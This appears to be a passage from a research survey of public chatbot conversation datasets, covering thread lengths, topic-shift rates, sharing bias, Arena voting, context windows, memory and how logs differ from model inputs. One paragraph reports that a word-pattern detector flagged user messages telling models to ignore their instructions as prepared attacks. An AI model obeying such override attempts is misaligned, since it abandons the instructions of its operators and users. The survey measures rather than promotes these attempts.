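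Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, analysed a ShareGPT file in which long threads had not been split. After they removed 2,708 records in which a user's message had no reply, the file contained 87,957 threads and 1,449,998 messages, which they call turns. By their count, 27.7% of threads ended within two messages, 42.8% within four and just over 65.5% within ten. The median was six messages, or three exchanges. A few very long threads, the longest with 998 messages, raised the mean to 16.48 messages, or about 8.2 exchanges.

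Deng and colleagues suggest that threads with more than 700 messages come from users who didn't start a new chat when they finished a topic. This is plausible, because even at the Bing Chat switch rate of 8.6%, a thread of 700 messages would contain about 30 topic shifts. But they didn't look for shifts within threads, and a long piece of fiction or role-play could fill 700 messages without changing topic.

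Deng and colleagues removed 8,412 threads as outliers to make their chart of thread lengths easier to read, using a standard rule that compares each length with the spread of the middle half of the data. Judging by their published percentages, every thread they removed had at least 25 messages. These threads made up just under 10% of the total but held at least 14% of the messages, and probably far more. They were left out only of the chart, so the averages above include them. Applying the rule before counting topic shifts would cause the same problem as filtering WildChat by length.

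### ShareChat and its five platforms

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a newer collection from the chatbot products' own share links. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for share-link addresses, then opened each page in an automated browser and saved its contents. The collection has 142,808 threads and 660,293 exchanges from five platforms, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Threads average 4.62 exchanges, with a median of two.

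Yan and colleagues report that ShareChat's threads are longer than those in earlier collections, and give ShareGPT an average of 3.51 exchanges. But their count of 94,145 ShareGPT conversations exactly matches the number of records in the split file, so 3.51 is almost certainly the average for pieces of conversations. In the file that Deng and colleagues used, ShareGPT's threads average 8.2 exchanges, more than ShareChat's.

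Platforms in ShareChat also differ widely from one another, and its average does not show this. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users respond to chatbots' answers and counted follow-ups, the user messages that come directly after a reply. A topic shift could occur at each follow-up. The study included only English threads with at least one follow-up and left out Claude, whose data had an incompatible format.

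| Platform | Threads in ShareChat | Mean exchanges, all threads | Mean follow-ups, threads with any | Median follow-ups, threads with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 5.28 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.92 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Claude | 946 | 4.49 | – | – |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.69 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.41 | 1.6 | 1 |

Gemini's threads are slightly shorter than ChatGPT's on average, but among threads with follow-ups its mean is much higher. Many of its users probably stopped after one exchange, while a few continued for a very long time. The median of three, the same as for ChatGPT and Grok, supports this, although the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same threads. Perplexity, which works more like a search engine, offers little opportunity to study topic shifts. Based on Yan and colleagues' totals, at least 59% of its threads have no follow-up.

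The average for a whole collection therefore depends on its mix of platforms. ChatGPT supplies 72% of ShareChat's threads and Grok 10%. In *sharetrawl*, a successor with 244,484 threads from nine platforms as of September 2026, ChatGPT supplies 47% and Grok 33%. Its maintainers say the mix reflects which links they can find, not how much people use each product.

ShareChat also contains little information about what a person did outside the shared thread. It includes user counts only for Perplexity, so researchers generally can't tell whether two threads came from the same person. Only ChatGPT and Grok threads have a timestamp for each message. Researchers could use these timestamps to find long breaks within a thread, but not to reconstruct a session that spans several threads.

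### Which threads people share

A thread appears in ShareChat only if its user shared it and the link became discoverable. For this reason, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used ShareChat to study political conversations, treats it as evidence about what people make public rather than about ordinary private use. OpenAI says shared pages aren't meant for search engines, and Anthropic asks search engines not to list them. A link that a user sends to one friend is therefore unlikely to reach a collection unless someone posts it or an archive saves it.

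What a thread contains may also depend on where someone posted the link. *sharetrawl* collects links from GitHub, Reddit, Hacker News and other sites. A programmer who links a chat in a code project is probably documenting one problem, while someone on Reddit may be showing off a funny reply from the end of a rambling chat. The maintainers write that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", but this is a judgement they don't back with measurements. They record where they found many of the links, so a researcher could compare topic-switch rates between sites.

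Sharing may favour threads with one topic or threads with several. A thread with several topics is more likely to contain something worth showing, but also something private. If Marta shared her whole first thread to show a colleague the spreadsheet formula, the colleague could also read her note to the landlord. She might instead share only the reply with the formula, or ask for it again in a new chat and share that.

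A simple model shows that the effect could go either way. Suppose each topic has a 2% chance of being worth sharing and a chance v of being too private to publish, and that everything is independent. If people share a thread when at least one topic is worth sharing and none is too private, then for a thread with m topics

chance of sharing = (1 − 0.98ᵐ) × (1 − v)ᵐ

If 10% of topics are too private to share, people would share 5.7% of five-topic threads and 1.8% of one-topic threads. At 50%, they would share 0.3% and 1%, respectively. The two rates are equal when about a third of topics are too private. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably differs between someone debugging code and someone asking about their health.

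The available evidence is inconclusive. Yan and colleagues had a model list the distinct things users wanted in each thread. The median was two for ChatGPT and Claude and one for the other platforms. Three of the researchers checked a sample and judged 96% of the listed intentions correct, but that figure doesn't account for intentions the model missed. A new intention also isn't necessarily a new topic, because users can switch tasks within the same topic.

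Biswas and Lin's data weakly suggest that shared threads stay on topic more. Their classifier set aside replies that didn't engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, including replies unrelated to the chatbot's answer. It set aside 19.6% of follow-ups in ShareChat and 33.5% in WildChat. Most real topic shifts should fall into this group, but it also includes vague acknowledgements and replies to answers that contain nothing to check, such as stories. The paper doesn't count unrelated replies separately. The platforms and countries also differ, so sharing might not be the cause even if ShareChat does have fewer topic shifts.

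Researchers sometimes filter these collections in ways that make them even more uniform. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which trains a system to choose a model for each message in a conversation, kept only ShareGPT threads of moderate length with "coherent intent flows". This filtering makes it easier to score whether the system met the user's goal, but it probably removes many threads in which the user changed the subject.

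None of these studies compares how often the topic shifts in shared and unshared threads from the same people, or measures how much of a thread comes after it is shared. Volunteers could supply the data for both by exporting their ChatGPT histories. OpenAI says that an export from a personal account includes a list of the conversations the user has shared. A researcher could count topic shifts in each volunteer's shared and unshared threads, then compare each public copy with the full thread to see how many exchanges are missing.

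## How side-by-side comparison sites shape conversations

Chatbot Arena is a free website where visitors compare two chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS opened it in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Many visitors come to test the models, which affects how long their conversations last and may affect how often they change topic.

### A visit, step by step

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how people compare models on the site. Suppose Marta asks for help with her cover letter. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. She can vote for either one, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. If she can't decide, she can keep chatting with both models and vote later. The site shows the models' names only after she votes, so their reputations can't sway her.

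This procedure gives visitors little reason to continue once they have a favourite. It is also awkward for real work. If Marta likes the opening of A's letter and asks for a less stiff version, B receives the same message, although its letter may open differently. A new question avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either model's previous answer.

Most visits are short. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 exchanges per conversation across 243,329 conversations up to January 2024. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed. About 86% of those votes came after a single exchange.

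Besides the format, the users may be part of the reason. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, who might ask short test questions on any site. They also removed conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, to keep the comparison anonymous. That rule would delete a thread containing "Are you ChatGPT?", an obvious test question. Longer threads are more likely to include one of these names, so the filtered data may understate both how often people test the models and how long conversations run.

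### After the vote

Once a visitor knows the models' names, the comparison is no longer blind, so another blind test needs a new pair of models. A redesigned interface, launched on 27 May 2025, makes this change within the conversation. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a visitor can vote and then ask a follow-up question, which goes to two newly drawn models. Both receive the winning reply in their conversation history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous reply from its own side of the screen.

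If Marta votes for A's cover letter and then asks about her oven, two models that did not handle her first request receive A's letter along with the question. If she had called the letters a tie, the new models would answer the same question with different letters in their conversation histories.

LMArena calls the whole sequence an evaluation session, which is closer to a thread than to a session bounded by idle time. Its 2025 release holds about 140,000 votes. Around 70% were the first in their sequence, so the average sequence had about 1.4 votes, though one had 118. Of the first votes under the new interface, 17.76% fell into a "multi-turn" category, and the other 82% or so were cast after one exchange. These figures suggest that roughly 58% of all votes judged the opening exchange of a sequence. LMArena also calculates separate ratings for multi-turn conversations.

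One pair of fields in the release holds only the exchanges since the last vote, and another field holds everything from the start. If a visitor asks six unrelated questions and votes after each one, the pair of fields would show six conversations with no topic shifts, while the other field would show one conversation with five shifts.

LMArena assumes that each sequence generally comes from one person talking about one topic, and it counts only the first vote in each sequence when it reports what people ask about. If Marta's second question is about her oven, LMArena counts only the cover letter. The release includes the full text, so a researcher could check how often the assumption is wrong.

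In March 2026 the site also began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a person talks to a single model, into comparisons. Votes from these comparisons have counted towards the rankings since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The comparisons include the earlier conversation, and the requests tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. The changelog doesn't give the number of earlier exchanges.

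### What LMSYS-Chat-1M contains

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same website and combines conversations from three interfaces: a chat with one model, an anonymous Arena battle between two random models, and a side-by-side chat with two models of the user's choice. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much of the data came from each. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) point out in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that the released data don't label the interface either.

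The single-model chat probably supplied a large share of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Vicuna-13B, one of the 25 models, accounts for 490,712 of them. It was the site's default, and random draws would be unlikely to give one model nearly half the data. The number of votes is further evidence. Chatbot Arena had collected only about 240,000 by January 2024, five months after the dataset ends. Even if all of them were cast during the collection period and each represented two conversations, one per model, they would account for less than half of the million. Battles that visitors abandoned without voting could add to that total.

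Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average 2.0 exchanges, compared with 1.2 in an earlier release of 33,000 Arena conversations, so those outside the side-by-side battles were probably longer. The median is still one exchange, according to Yan and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues analysed the 777,453 English conversations and found that about 30% go past the first exchange. These longer conversations average four exchanges each and contain all 721,020 places where a topic shift could occur.

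The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, an average of just under five per address. But the published fields include no user identifier, so nobody outside the project can tell which conversations came from the same address. If someone asked five models the same question, the data would show five separate conversations.

### Mixed tasks or model testing?

The switch rate in the LMSYS sample, as labeled by GPT-4, was 21.8%, far above the 8.6% that people found in Bing Chat. LMSYS users may have brought several real tasks to the same thread, or they may have been trying out a new chatbot with a string of unrelated questions.

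People certainly used the site for testing. Zheng and colleagues say that most users were hobbyists and researchers interested in "trying and testing the latest LLMs", and they found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have sent. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) tried to remove automated prompts from the English part, which left 295,000 of about 777,000 conversations. One prompt, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", appeared almost 1,000 times. Their filter probably caught some ordinary users too, because it removed conversations whose first messages shared their first or last 25 characters, and an opening such as "Can you explain to me how" is already 25 characters long.

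Zeng and colleagues found another sign that people were testing the models. Their word-pattern detector flagged attempts to pressure the model, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, in 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages. They suggest that people arrived with a prepared attack to see whether it would work. That is plausible, but these messages are far too rare to explain a switch rate of 21.8%.

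Most of this evidence concerns how conversations begin, but the switch rate depends on what people do next. A visitor who tries one question and leaves doesn't affect the rate. Also, more than half of the possible shifts in the LMSYS sample come from threads that Das and colleagues chose for their length. Testing could raise the rate only if people put several unrelated questions into one thread, which is easier in a single-model chat than in a series of battles.

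A fairly small group of testers could have a large effect on the overall rate of topic shifts. If testers changed topic at 80% of opportunities and everyone else did so at the Bing Chat rate, testers would need to account for only about 18% of opportunities to bring the overall rate to 21.8%. The published thread that moves from a gingerbread man to Lisp and then to "describe yourself" looks like this kind of testing, though one example can't show how common it was.

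The raw rates may also overstate how much there is to explain. Correcting for GPT-4's likely errors could lower the LMSYS rate to about 14%, not far above the corrected rate of about 11.5% for the engineers Nakamura and Eguchi observed, who had real work to do. Testing probably accounts for some of the shifts in LMSYS, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of them.

Each available release lacks something needed to settle the question. Arena describes the fields in the 33,000 conversations, and Chen and colleagues describe the fields in the vote log.

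| Release | Period | Interface | Message text | What links conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | All three, unlabelled | Yes | Nothing |
| 33,000 Arena conversations | April to June 2023 | Two-model comparisons | Yes | Anonymised user ID |
| Arena vote log | April 2023 to August 2024 | Anonymous battles | No | Code based on IP address |
| LMArena release | April to July 2025 | Two-model comparisons | Yes | ID for each sequence of votes |

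The 33,000 conversations are the best place to look for people testing models in battles. Each includes a user ID, a timestamp and the text, so a researcher could find people who sent the same question to several pairs of models. These people are almost certainly comparing models, whereas someone who keeps revising the same letter over several exchanges probably needs the letter. But researchers can't use this release to learn how people behaved in single-model chats.

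Labels for the three LMSYS interfaces would help show whether comparing models affects how often people change topic. *VisionArena*, a later collection of conversations about images, already separates 200,000 ordinary chats from 30,000 anonymous battles. If people changed topic much more often in the battles, that would suggest that comparing models has an effect. If the rates were similar, people might be mixing real tasks or testing models in both settings.

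Histories from people's own accounts would provide a better baseline. Wang and colleagues have ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 users, who presumably had less reason to test a product they used every day. A fair comparison would need the same detector for both collections, because Wang and colleagues' vocabulary rule never splits short histories. It would also have to account for the difference in dates, since their data extend to October 2025 and the LMSYS threads are from 2023.

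Arena's conversion of 10% of direct chats into side-by-side comparisons in 2026 offers the most direct test of the format's effect. If Arena chooses those chats at random, the people in converted and unconverted chats should be alike on average. A researcher could then compare the next messages in the two groups to see whether being asked to judge two replies makes people more likely to change topic. This test would not show how many people came to the site to test models.

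### What one exchange can measure

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* describes a vote as a record of which model a person preferred after reading both replies to a prompt they wrote. This comparison is sound for the opening exchange, because both models receive the same message with no earlier conversation and the person who asked the question judges the answers.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles and fact-check the replies. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The votes therefore measure preferences reasonably well, but voters sometimes prefer an incorrect answer.

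People's preferences between two answers also seem more stable than their judgements of whether an answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on the same pairs of unchanged models. In 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The site combines votes into one rating per model. On its usual scale, when ties are left out,

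chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A model rated 400 points higher should win ten times for every loss. The formula has no term for how far into a conversation the vote comes, so a rating based mostly on opening exchanges can hide a weakness later on. Suppose 86% of votes follow one exchange and A wins 60% of them, but it wins only 40% of the rest. A would still win 57% overall and rank above B.

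Users who vote after the first exchange can't see whether either model would fail to follow an earlier instruction, contradict itself or carry details from one task into another. These problems could appear in a longer conversation, and the model that writes the better first reply won't necessarily handle them better.

Model rankings can change when votes from later in a conversation are counted. When LMArena counted all the votes in each sequence instead of only the first, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Which models wrote the earlier replies could be part of the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. In the 2026 comparisons taken from direct chats, Arena found that models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from their own company's models, and it now corrects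 the rankings for this.

A multi-turn ranking avoids some of these problems but still provides little evidence about long threads. A thread needs only two exchanges to count as multi-turn, which is too few to show what happens at the twentieth. The sample of threads is also skewed. If people are supposed to continue only when they can't choose between the replies, they will continue more often when the first replies are close in quality. A model with much better opening replies may therefore have few longer threads to judge.

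In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking of models that carry out tasks. It uses more than votes, including signs such as whether people download the files a model makes or try again. Since September, its score for how well a model follows the user's directions has covered every reply that Arena can judge, including those late in a session. An average over all replies can still hide a decline over a session, but researchers could look for one in scores for individual replies.

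## The difference between the logged conversation and what the model saw

A researcher can't blame a poor reply on the length of a thread without knowing what text the model received. Logs rarely record this, because they usually hold only what the user could see.

### What the input adds

Suppose Marta opens a new thread and types "Find me somewhere to eat on Friday". The log shows only that message, but the model's input may have included much more.

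| Added material | What it might be here |
|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions from the product's maker | How to format an answer and which tools the model can use |
| Custom instructions, which a user writes once for all threads | "Keep answers short" |
| Memories from other threads | Marta is spending the weekend in Lisbon |
| Retrieved passages | Lines from a stored guidebook that match her question |
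| File contents | The itinerary she attached |
| Tool results | Restaurant listings from a web search |

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It doesn't search the user's history for every reply, so a memory may be in the input for one reply and not the next. Memory can also shape a reply indirectly, as in OpenAI's example of ChatGPT using a person's location or diet to refine a restaurant search. The log might then show a list of vegan restaurants in a thread where nobody had mentioned being vegan.

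ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of this personal context below a reply. The list may be incomplete, and OpenAI leaves it out of shared links, so collections built from those links can't include it. Even a volunteer's complete chat history may not contain everything that influenced a reply, because ChatGPT may keep a memory from a chat after the user deletes the chat.

### What the input leaves out

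Besides dropping or summarising early exchanges, a product may remove the reasoning that a model wrote before an earlier reply. The user may still be able to see this reasoning even though the model no longer receives it. In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated new replies to prompts from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M to predict reply length. For a reasoning model, they kept only the first exchange of each conversation, because compressed or dropped reasoning would have made the lengths of later replies inconsistent.

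Developers can remove old tool results too. An example in Anthropic's *Context editing* starts clearing them once the input exceeds 30,000 tokens, but keeps the three most recent tool uses and exempts web searches. The developer's log could still hold every result, including those the model no longer receives.

### Forty exchanges with an 8,000-token limit

Imagine a product with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Its instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each exchange takes 500. The limit, or context window, covers the reply as well as the input, as Anthropic defines it, so the current exchange needs its full 500 tokens. That leaves room for

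(8,000 − 1,000) ÷ 500 = 14 exchanges

The whole thread fits through exchange 14. If the product drops the oldest exchanges first, the model no longer receives the first exchange from exchange 15 on. At exchange 40, it receives only exchanges 27 to 39 and the user's new message. That is the same amount of text as at exchange 14, although the log is almost three times as long.

Suppose the product instead writes a 500-token summary of everything so far whenever the next exchange won't fit. It first does this at exchange 15, and the total falls from 8,000 tokens to 2,000. The total then grows until exchange 28, when the product summarises the old summary together with exchanges 15 to 27. At exchange 40 the window is full again. The model has exchanges 28 to 39 word for word, but exchanges 1 to 14 have been summarised twice. The product summarises again at exchange 41, and the log doesn't record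 any of these sudden drops in the total.

Memory can carry a task into this thread from another one. Suppose the product drops old exchanges but adds a 200-token memory, which leaves room for only 13 exchanges. The memory records that Marta is applying for a museum job and wants her cover letter to sound informal. If she asks at exchange 40 for "a closing paragraph for the letter", and nothing earlier in the thread concerns a letter, a reader of the log would see a topic shift and a request with no context, but the model has enough information to continue a task she began elsewhere.

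| How the product handles length | Exchanges available at exchange 40 | Other material | Total tokens, with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1–40 | Instructions | 21,000 |
| Drops the oldest | 27–40 | Instructions | 8,000 |
| Summarises | 28–40 | Instructions and a summary of 1–27 | 8,000 |
| Drops the oldest and adds memory | 28–40 | Instructions and the memory | 7,700 |

A saved memory could also give the model information from the start of the same thread when the original exchange is no longer in its input. If Marta says at exchange 3 that she is vegan and the product saves this, the model may still receive that fact at exchange 40.

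### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2026

Real limits are usually larger, and they vary by product, plan and model. A mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a total window of 27,000 tokens for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) reports OpenAI's September figures for paid plans as 54,000 or 128,000 tokens for instant models and 256,000 or 400,000 for reasoning models.

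Users have less of the window than these totals suggest. OpenAI estimates that free users have room for about 12 pages of their own input, because system instructions, memories and the model's reasoning share the space. Anthropic's and Google's conversions imply roughly 400 and 670 tokens per page. At those rates, 12 pages would be about 4,800 to 8,000 tokens, a range that includes the 7,000 available for exchanges in the example. OpenAI doesn't specify whether earlier exchanges count towards the 12 pages.

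Published limits can also conflict. A help page from OpenAI lists a limit of 16,000 tokens, not 27,000, for free users of the same model. The larger number may include text that the smaller one leaves out, or OpenAI may have changed the limit.

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a context window of a million tokens for newer models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000 for the rest. Claude summarises long chats only if the user has code execution turned on, so two people on the same plan could have equally long threads but very different model inputs. Claude can still consult the full history after summarising it, so an old message might reappear word for word.

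Summarising can begin before the window is full. In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, Sonnet 5 has a million-token window, but summarising begins at 500,000 tokens. Other companies' chatbots may also summarise, since Anthropic offers developers a similar feature, and its *Compaction* recommends the feature for products where people keep one chat going for a long time.

In April 2026 Google gave Gemini users without a paid plan a context window of 32,000 tokens, and paying users 128,000 or a million. Google warns that replies may not take everything into account if the content exceeds the window, but doesn't explain what Gemini removes. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how Gemini can also use saved information and past chats.

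Some Gemini users think the usable history is much shorter than advertised. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* quotes one who put it at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, on plans advertised as having a million tokens. Google had not yet responded to the outlet's questions. A few complaints don't establish a limit, and the visible chat would look the same whether the model never received the old messages or received them but failed to use them.

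These differences matter for threads of ordinary length. ChatGPT exchanges in ShareChat average about 1,370 tokens, according to Yan and colleagues, so a thread of 40 exchanges would hold about 55,000. That is twice the free plan's window and slightly more than the 54,000 tokens on the cheaper paid plans, but only about 5% of Claude's largest window. The comparison is rough because Yan and colleagues counted tokens using Llama 2's method, and companies count them differently.

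The model can change during a thread. When a user reaches the limit for one of ChatGPT's thinking models, ChatGPT may continue with another, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A user who has selected "Latest" can also get a newer model after an update. Gemini users who use up their allowance for its stronger models can continue the same chat with a faster one.

### A thread can be a tree

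Edits and regenerated replies split a thread into branches, like a tree. Suppose Marta uses both while working on her cover letter.

| Step | What Marta does | What the new input contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a cover letter | Her request |
| 2 | Regenerates the reply | Her request |
| 3 | Asks for a shorter letter | Her request, the second draft and the new message |
| 4 | Edits step 3 to ask for a less stiff opening instead | Her request, the second draft and the edited message |
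| 5 | Asks for a line about her degree | Everything on the step 4 branch and the new message |

The tree has three endings: the first draft, the shorter letter and the letter with the line about her degree. It contains five replies, but the last one is only the third on its branch. When the model wrote that reply, its input included neither the first draft nor the request for a shorter letter.

A dataset can store this tree in several ways, each of which changes what a researcher measures.

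| What the dataset keeps | Threads | Exchanges | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final branch | 1 | 3 | Marta's dissatisfaction with two replies disappears |
| Everything in time order | 1 | 5 | The last reply seems to follow messages the model never received |
| Every branch as its own thread | 3 | 6 | The exchange with the second draft counts twice |

Edits can also create false topic shifts. If Marta had replaced her request for a shorter letter with a question about her oven, a list in time order would show the request followed by the oven question. On the branch she kept, the oven question directly follows the second draft. Edits further back in a thread have a greater effect. If someone at exchange 40 edits exchange 5, the model's input goes back to that point, but a list in time order would number the new reply as exchange 41.

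### What three public datasets record

WildChat comes closest to recording the model input, because each request its server logged included the earlier conversation. Zhao and colleagues also fixed a problem in the chat software they adapted, which replaced special characters in the history with HTML codes. Without the fix, a less-than sign in a user's program could have reached the model as "&amp;lt;" in the next turn. Users had no accounts, so the site probably didn't carry memories between conversations. The paper doesn't describe what happened when a conversation exceeded a model's limit.

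The public version still differs from what the models received, because Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details before releasing it. If someone asked for a guest list in alphabetical order, the model would have had the real names, but a researcher checking the answer might not. ShareChat removed personal details in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues list five fields for each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M: an ID, the model's name, the text, a language label and a label for unsafe content. The website's code is public, so a researcher could study how a particular version assembled the model's input. But the conversations have no dates, so it is hard to tell which version was running when each one took place.

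ShareChat's contents vary by platform. The details Yan and colleagues list would help explain some replies, but they don't include the model's full input for any platform.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | Yes, minus personal details | Yes | Yes, minus personal details |
| Time of each exchange | Yes | No | ChatGPT and Grok |
| Model | Version | Name | Version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini |
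| Visible reasoning | No | No | Grok and Claude |
| Cited web sources | No | No | Perplexity and Grok |
| Memories and custom instructions | No | No | No |
| Record of dropped or summarised text | No | No | No |

A cited source is also only partial evidence of what a model received, because a link identifies a web page but not which passage the product retrieved or what the page contained at the time.

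### "The model changed at exchange 40, so the long history caused it"

Suppose that at exchange 26 a user asks for answers of no more than three sentences. The chatbot complies through exchange 39, then writes a full page at exchange 40. A researcher who has only the log might conclude that the long history made the model stop following the instruction.

In the example where the product drops the oldest exchanges, exchange 26 was available at exchange 39 but gone at exchange 40, so the model no longer received the instruction. It still had 13 short replies to imitate, which might have kept its answers short, but it had no instruction to continue. The input was also no longer than at exchange 14, so a larger input wasn't the problem.

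The length of the thread mattered here because it pushed the instruction out of the context window, and a larger window would have kept it in. A larger window would not have helped if the model had received the instruction and failed to follow it, but the log would look the same in either case.

Several other missing facts could also defeat the researcher's conclusion.

| Missing fact | What might have happened at exchange 40 |
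|---|---|
| Contents of a summary | The product summarised the thread and left out the request for short answers |
| Model version | The user reached a usage limit and another model took over |
| Memories and custom instructions | The user had asked for fuller answers in another thread |
| Retrieved passages and tool results | A search returned a long page, and the model covered all of it |
| Branches | The user had edited exchange 26, so the request was on an abandoned branch |
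| Variation between replies | The same model would usually have given a short answer to the same input |

A change of model is especially easy to mistake for an effect of conversation length. People reach usage limits by sending many messages, so these changes will tend to happen late in long stretches of use. An average over thousands of threads could show a steady decline after exchange 30 even if no individual model got worse. More data would make that average more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

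Reply times in ShareChat present a similar problem. Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to reply faster later in a thread (a correlation of −0.24 between position and reply time), while Grok tended to reply more slowly (0.32). They suggest that ChatGPT may reuse earlier computation or manage its history more efficiently, and that Grok's growing history slows it down. These explanations are plausible, but ChatGPT's later replies would also be faster on average if they were shorter, if some users had switched to a faster model, or if people with long threads had used faster models from the start. Knowing how much text each model received would show whether the history was growing.

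The best test is to send the original input for exchange 40 to the same model version many times, then repeat this with the early exchanges removed. Huang and colleagues similarly removed parts of the history from WildChat threads. Removing early exchanges changes both the content and the length of the input, so replacing them with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two effects.

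### The fields a log would need

A log could support this test if it kept the following information for every reply.

| Field | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The complete model input, in order, with each part labelled | What the model received from the thread, summaries, memories, files and tools |
| An ID for each message and for the one it follows | Which branch the reply belongs to |
| Exact model version and settings, including the reasoning level | Whether the product or user changed the model |
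| Number of tokens in the input, and the limit that applied | Whether the input was still growing |
| Time of the request | Whether the reply came before or after a product update |
| Markers where text was later removed for privacy | Whether a rerun would use the original text |

Storing every input in full would take a lot of space. In the 40-exchange example where the product drops old exchanges, the inputs and replies would total about 275,000 tokens, nearly 14 times the length of the visible thread. A log could instead store each piece of text once and record which pieces went into each input.

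Privacy is a harder problem, because the model's input may include someone's email or details from chats they never agreed to publish. A public dataset could leave out that text but still record its type and length, and whether the product had dropped or summarised anything. Researchers couldn't rerun those exchanges exactly, but they could find threads where one unchanged model received the full history with no added memories, and look for an effect of conversation length in those.

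## How boundary choices change measured length and topic mix

Even with a complete log, a researcher has to choose what counts as one conversation. An invented log of 100 people illustrates how much this choice matters. Ninety people each have one thread of two exchanges on a single topic. The other ten each have one thread of 60 exchanges covering 12 topics, with five exchanges on each. The log holds 780 exchanges, 180 from the short threads and 600 from the long ones.

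| What counts as a conversation | Conversations | Mean exchanges | Median exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole thread | 100 | 7.8 | 2 |
| Each piece of a thread cut every ten exchanges | 150 | 5.2 | 2 |
| The first ten exchanges of a thread | 100 | 2.8 | 2 |
| A topic segment | 210 | 3.7 | 5 |
| The first exchange of a thread | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the threads by topic moves the mean and the median in opposite directions. The mean falls from 7.8 to 3.7 exchanges because the 60-exchange threads are split up. The median rises from 2 to 5 because the split produces 120 five-exchange segments, which outnumber the 90 short threads. Whether conversations appear shorter or longer after the division therefore depends on which of the two statistics a researcher reports.

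Boundary choices also change the number of topic shifts. The full log has 110 shifts in 680 possible places, a switch rate of 16.2%. Cutting every ten exchanges, much as LMSYS split ShareGPT threads to fit a model's length limit, happens to put every cut on a topic shift, which removes 50 shifts and lowers the rate to 9.5%. If the topics had uneven lengths and every cut fell in the middle of one, all 110 shifts would remain and the rate would rise to 17.5%, because each cut removes a place where a shift could have occurred. Keeping only the first ten exchanges of each conversation leaves ten shifts and a rate of 5.6%.

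### Length-biased sampling

If a researcher picks one of the 100 threads at random, the chance of getting a long one is 10%. If the researcher picks one of the 780 exchanges at random, the chance that it comes from a long thread is 600 ÷ 780, or 77%. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling: the longer a thread is, the more chances it has of being picked. In general,

share of exchanges in threads of length t = t × f(t) ÷ μ

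where f(t) is the share of threads with that length and μ is the mean length. For the long threads, this is 60 × 0.1 ÷ 7.8 = 0.77.

The average thread has 7.8 exchanges, but a randomly chosen exchange comes from a thread of 46.6 on average. Researchers studying how people use a chatbot probably need the first figure, while those studying how much history usually precedes a reply need something closer to the second. Rating randomly chosen replies gives ten people 77% of the weight, so researchers could easily mistake those ten people's habits for everyone's.

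This bias is easy to correct if the log records each thread's full length. Giving each sampled exchange a weight of 1/t makes every thread count equally.

In real data, the topic mix also depends on whether conversations or turns are counted. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. Translation accounted for 9.06% of conversations and tutoring for 5.85%, but tutoring conversations were longer, averaging 3.13 turns compared with 1.35 for translation. Multiplying each share by its average length shows that tutoring took up about one and a half times as many turns as translation, despite accounting for fewer conversations.

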